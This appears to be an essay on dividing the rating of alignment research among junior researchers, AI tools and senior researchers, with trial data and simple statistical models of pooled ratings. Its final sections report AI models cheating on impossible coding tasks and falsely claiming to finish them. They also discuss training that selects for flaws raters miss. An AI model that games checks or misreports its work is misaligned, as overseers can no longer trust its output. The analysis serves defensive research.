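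The newest models have been tested less on peer review than on research work in general. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gives models tasks from its own staff's work, including planning research projects, and grades the results by hand. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported 82% for Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble picking out the key findings.

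The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. More time or a better search would not obviously fix this bias. It matters most when an AI rater scores research by AI systems, because a reward signal based on its scores would favour work like the rater's own, including the reused ideas and unrevised first attempts.

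## Dividing the rating work between juniors, AI tools and senior researchers

A company with few senior alignment researchers could have juniors use an AI tool to check papers for errors, and save the seniors' time for judging importance. This is plausible because a checklist helped novices catch reporting gaps, and AI systems have become good at finding flaws. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. But a tool that reviews well on its own may not help the person using it review better.

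### What AI help does for human raters

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science study. Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT freely. AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves. Every team tried to reproduce the published numbers, looked for coding errors, and proposed two robustness checks.

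| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the published numbers | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further analyses | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the study's claims) as the teams without AI. Perhaps they spent their attention on whatever ChatGPT pointed out, or felt less responsible for finding errors themselves. Their count of minor errors was slightly higher, but that difference could easily be chance. The AI-assisted teams took 93 minutes on average to reproduce the results and the other teams took 82, which is no clear difference. In later interviews, though, members of AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work.

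The gap in major errors is less certain than it looks. The counts varied enormously between teams, and the teams without AI that used one statistics package, Stata, did much better than everyone else. Participants became coauthors regardless of how well they did, so they had little reason to try hard. The models date from 2024, and current ones would surely do far better than 37% when leading the work. The result for AI-assisted teams may last longer, because if people look less carefully when they have a tool, a better tool gives them even more reason to look less carefully.

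The large trials in peer review have mostly tested other kinds of help. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected half of the roughly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 to receive AI feedback on their drafts. The tool flagged vague criticisms for reviewers to make specific, passages that might answer their questions, and rude remarks. It never suggested new criticisms, so the trial can't show whether AI help leads reviewers to find more errors.

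Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of those not selected to receive it. Two researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and they preferred the new one 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues gave them only reviews that incorporated most of the suggestions. The feedback did not change average scores, and any effect on acceptance was too small to detect.

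A review can become clearer without becoming more accurate. In one exchange, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the tool pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 instead. The new question was more precise, but the authors still had a criticism to answer, even though the reviewer had made the original one by overlooking the Llama 2 results.

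At ICML 2026, the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models and others to one that allowed limited help from them. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the policy had almost no effect on scores, confidence or decisions, though it made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer. In a survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway, so the two groups' actual use of language models differed less than the policies did.

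*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences and found that AI-assisted reviews were more lenient towards weaker papers. But those reviewers chose whether to use AI, and reviewers in a hurry may be both more lenient and more likely to use it. The ICML experiment avoids this problem, but an average effect near zero could still result from leniency towards weak papers offsetting harshness towards strong ones.

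NeurIPS is running a better test. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, to use a language model with little guidance, or to use one with more structured guidance. Senior reviewers then assess the reviews without knowing which method each reviewer used. No results seem to be public yet.

### Whether juniors gain more than seniors

AI help seems to make beginners more thorough. In *ReviewFlow* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2024), 16 inexperienced reviewers each reviewed two short papers, one with an AI tool and one with only a rubric and an example review. The tool asked questions about each section, suggested relevant papers the authors had not cited, and turned the reviewer's notes into an outline. The beginners named more weaknesses with the tool, but still struggled to tell authors how to fix them.

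The study had no senior group, so it can't show whether juniors or seniors gain more from an AI tool. Brodeur and colleagues recruited everyone from master's students to professors, but their main results don't separate teams by seniority, so the question remains open. Juniors may gain more because they have more gaps for a tool to fill, but seniors may gain more because they should be better at rejecting its false alarms, which matters a great deal if a third of the weaknesses it lists are wrong. A trial comparing the two groups would have to count false alarms as well as real errors.

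A rater with a list of criticisms still has to judge the paper as a whole. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models predict whether a conference would accept a paper from the comments in a review. The predictions were generally better with human reviewers' comments than with the models' comments. The human comments may not have been wiser, since the human reviewers had helped make the decisions. But the result suggests that an AI review can contain many plausible points and still be little help in reaching a verdict.

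### Why errors and importance pool differently

Several people looking for errors can do much better than one, because a single confirmed catch is enough. Once a rater points out that a probe's test prompts duplicate its training prompts, anyone can check, and it doesn't matter that the others missed it. If each of *k* raters catches a flaw with probability *p*, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of them catches it is

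1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each rater catches 29% of the errors, as the *BMJ*'s reviewers did on their first paper, and raters miss errors independently of one another, three raters would catch 64% (1 − 0.71³) and five would catch 82%.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If three raters each wrongly object to one sound paper in ten, together they will object to 27% of the sound papers. Someone must therefore check each reported flaw, but confirming a flaw usually takes much less time than finding it.

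The formula also overestimates how many flaws a group of raters will catch if some flaws are hard for everyone. Suppose each rater catches 58% of the ordinary flaws and none of the obscure ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each rater still catches 29% overall, but three raters together catch only 46%, and no number of raters can catch more than 50%.

Importance works differently, because nobody can prove that a question matters by pointing to a line in the paper. If a company funded every project that one rater in five loved, it would often be funding that rater's mistakes. Averaging the ratings lets the mistakes partly cancel. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* ratings has reliability

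*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, roughly the agreement between ICLR reviewers scoring contribution, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 0.56. Ten raters raise it to 0.71, and reaching 0.9 takes 36. A company can therefore improve its error-catching quickly by adding a few raters, but it would need many more to judge importance consistently.

Averaging also has a drawback, since the other raters outvote the first rater to see the value of a strange project. A funder could still support some of these projects by letting each rater choose one outright. Raters can also share the reasons for their scores. In *TASTE*, discussion in pairs seems to have improved agreement more than averaging the partners' scores did.

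Neither formula accounts for a bias that all the raters share. If five raters from the same school all overrate probes, the calculated reliability will be high, but the average rating will still be wrong. Adding a sixth from that school would raise the calculated reliability without correcting the average.

### When everyone uses the same model

Raters who rely on the same AI model come to miss the same flaws, even if they come from different schools. Suppose the model finds half the flaws in a set of papers, and every junior who uses it reports all of those. Because the juniors trust the model, each finds only 10% of the remaining flaws, instead of the 29% they would have found unaided.

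| Number of juniors | Flaws caught without the model | Flaws caught with the model |
|---|---|---|
| One | 29% | 55% |
| Three | 64% | 64% |
| Five | 82% | 70% |

The model would look very successful in a trial that tested juniors one at a time, since it nearly doubles the number of flaws each one catches. But a company that already has three juniors read every paper would gain nothing from the model, and one that uses five would do worse with it. These numbers are invented, and a model that found 90% of the flaws would help any of these groups. Still, the example shows why a tool's effect on one rater can't be multiplied by the number of raters.

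The same problem affects scores. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a discussion paper on AI in journal reviewing, models each reviewer's report as a mixture of the reviewer's own judgment and an AI review that all the reviewers see. Let *w* be the weight they put on the AI review, *A* its error variance (the average squared error) and *H* the error variance of one person working alone. If the people's own errors are independent, the average of *m* reports has an error variance of

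*w*²*A* + (1 − *w*)²*H*/*m*

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term, because they all share the AI review's error in the first. Suppose *A* and *H* are both 1 and the reviewers give the AI review half the weight. For a single reviewer, using the AI review lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.5. For three reviewers, the variance is 0.33 with or without it. For ten, using it raises the variance from 0.1 to 0.275, and adding more reviewers who use it the same way can never bring the variance below 0.25.

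The larger groups could also benefit from the AI review if they gave it less weight. When *A* and *H* are equal, the best weight is 1/(*m* + 1), which treats the AI system as one more rater. Three reviewers would then have an error variance of 0.25, better than the 0.33 they had before. People can't easily give a score exactly a quarter of the weight in their heads, so a company should collect their scores before showing them the AI system's, and do the averaging itself.

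*Fighting Fire with Fire* nevertheless proposes showing reviewers the AI review first, together with the authors' reply to it. Reviewers could then spend less time on mechanical checks and more on what the work contributes. If the time saved makes their own judgment much more accurate, that gain could outweigh the error they share with the AI review. The model also assumes that the AI review is right on average. If it consistently undervalued unfamiliar ideas, averaging would not remove the bias, whether reviewers read it before or after judging the paper themselves.

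### A hundred papers and fifty senior hours

Suppose a company has 100 papers, 40 of them with a fatal flaw, and 50 hours of senior researchers' time to rate them. If the seniors read every paper for half an hour, they spend 20 hours on papers that should be rejected regardless of their research question.

Now suppose a junior with AI help reads the papers first and rejects 28 of the flawed ones and 6 of the sound ones. That leaves 66 papers, 12 of them flawed. The seniors can give each one about 45 minutes, and the time they spend on sound papers rises from 30 hours to nearly 41.

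They could also keep each reading at half an hour. The 66 papers would then take 33 hours, leaving 17 hours for second opinions on 34 of them. If importance ratings are as noisy as ICLR's, this is probably the better use of the time, because a second rater would raise the reliability from 0.2 to 0.33. Nobody knows what effect an extra quarter of an hour per reading would have.

The company loses six sound papers, a tenth of the total. If the junior rejected them at random, the company loses about a tenth of the sound papers' value on average. The loss could be much greater if the junior and the AI tool tend to mistake unusual methods for errors, because the most original papers would then be the most likely to be rejected. No one would notice the pattern, because no senior would see the rejected papers.

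Preventing this would take fairly little time. If the junior has to write down the fatal flaw in each rejected paper, a senior might need five minutes to confirm it. Checking all 34 rejections would take just under three hours. Even if the senior restored all six sound papers, they would still have 39 minutes for each of the 72 papers left.

The 12 flawed papers that got through are harder to deal with. The seniors may catch a few, but the junior and the tool both missed these flaws, so they are probably harder than average to spot. The seniors may also look less carefully because they believe somebody has already checked. A company that asked them to judge only importance would let all 12 through.

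The case also depends on senior researchers being the best judges of importance, which nobody has shown for alignment. If they aren't, the company could get more reliable ratings for the same money by averaging those of several juniors who work on the topic.

### How adding scores can reward the wrong paper

Dividing the work produces two scores for each paper, but training an AI system usually requires one. The simplest solution is to add them. Suppose paper A is a careful study of a trivial question and scores 9 out of 10 for soundness and 2 for importance. Paper B is a rougher study of a question that matters and scores 6 and 7. B's total is 13 and A's is 11, so training makes the system more likely to produce papers like B.

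Now suppose a weak rater can't tell which paper is more important and gives each a 5 for importance. A wins by 14 to 11. The soundness scores are correct and the rater was only being cautious about importance, but training now favours careful studies of trivial questions. When every paper gets the same importance score, the reward signal measures only soundness.

Multiplying the scores doesn't help. With good ratings, B wins 42 to 18, but with the weak rater's, A wins 45 to 30. Averaging in one good rater doesn't help enough either. If four weak raters give each paper a 5 for importance and one good rater gives A a 2 and B a 7, the averages are 4.4 for A and 5.4 for B, so A still wins 13.4 to 11.4. The good rater would need more than 60% of the weight to reverse the result. Averaging cancels random errors, but raters who always choose the middle of the scale don't make random errors. Including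 them only reduces the weight of the rater who can see a difference.

AI raters may be especially prone to using only a narrow range of ratings. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in the overall ratings from reviews written entirely by language models. The problem may be smaller or larger for ratings of importance alone.

A company could instead use soundness as a threshold, for example by rejecting any paper that scores below 6, and then rank the rest by importance. The good rater would put B first. The weak rater would produce a tie, but the company would notice it and could send both papers to somebody else. The threshold would also stop an exciting question from making up for a fatal flaw. But a system in training would have no reason to raise a paper's soundness above 6.

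### When training favours the errors that raters miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that training on human feedback makes the flaws in a system's research depend on who judges it. The system learns to produce research that looks correct to the people judging it, so the mistakes that remain are mostly the ones those people are least likely to catch.

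Selection alone can produce this effect. Suppose that of 100 machine-written papers, 20 have an obvious flaw that a rater catches 90% of the time, and 20 have a subtle flaw that the rater catches 10% of the time. The rater accepts all 60 sound papers, 2 with obvious flaws and 18 with subtle ones. The share of flawed papers falls from 40% to 25%, but a second rater with the same catch rates, who would have caught half of the original flaws, will catch only 18% of those that remain.

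Training on the accepted papers makes the system write more papers like them, including the 18 with subtle flaws. It could also make subtle flaws more common than they were at first, because a paper with, for example, undetected data leakage may score higher than a sound one with a disappointing result.

Bowkis and colleagues add that AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers don't think to look for. For example, a system might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. They also worry that people may overestimate how much evidence several papers provide together. Ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe may provide little more evidence than one if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models behave. Papers by copies of the same AI system are more likely to share such an assumption than papers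 by ten different teams.

The evidence for the central claim is indirect. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29% of the time. These results show that current training can produce misleading work. But people caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They expect this to change as the tasks get harder to check.

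Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers also learn to please reviewers, but argue that the pressure on AI systems is stronger. This seems right, since a researcher may get a few hundred reviews in a career, while a system in training can get that many scores in minutes. Researchers also have other reasons to avoid mistakes, such as their reputation among colleagues who will try to build on the work.

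Another reply is that science usually corrects its errors. Physicists, for example, gave up the ether, an invisible medium they thought carried light, after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues answer that alignment may not get the chance, because a company that wrongly concludes a system is safe could release it before anyone finds the mistake. This is a strong argument about the final decision to release a system, but a weaker one about the many smaller results that lead up to it. If a paper exaggerates how well a probe works, other teams will probably find out when they use it. They are less likely to notice that the probe measures the wrong thing, because that is a matter of judgment and they may share the paper's assumptions.

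Developers could also try to improve the reward signal. They could train systems on tasks that people can check, such as predicting the results of experiments, and hope that the skill carries over to judgments that people can't check. But nobody can confirm that it has carried over without being able to judge the harder task. Developers could also break a hard judgment into easier parts that people can rate separately. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods can recombine the parts correctly when the errors in them are related.

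A company can at least measure how much its raters miss. It could have senior researchers search a random sample of accepted papers for errors, with plenty of time and without the AI tool that the juniors used, and keep the results out of training. If the juniors found fewer and fewer errors while the seniors found as many as before, the system would probably be learning to get errors past the juniors. The audit would lose its value if the company used the seniors' findings as a reward signal, because training would select for errors that the seniors miss too. The audit also can't reveal flaws that nobody in the field knows how to recognise.
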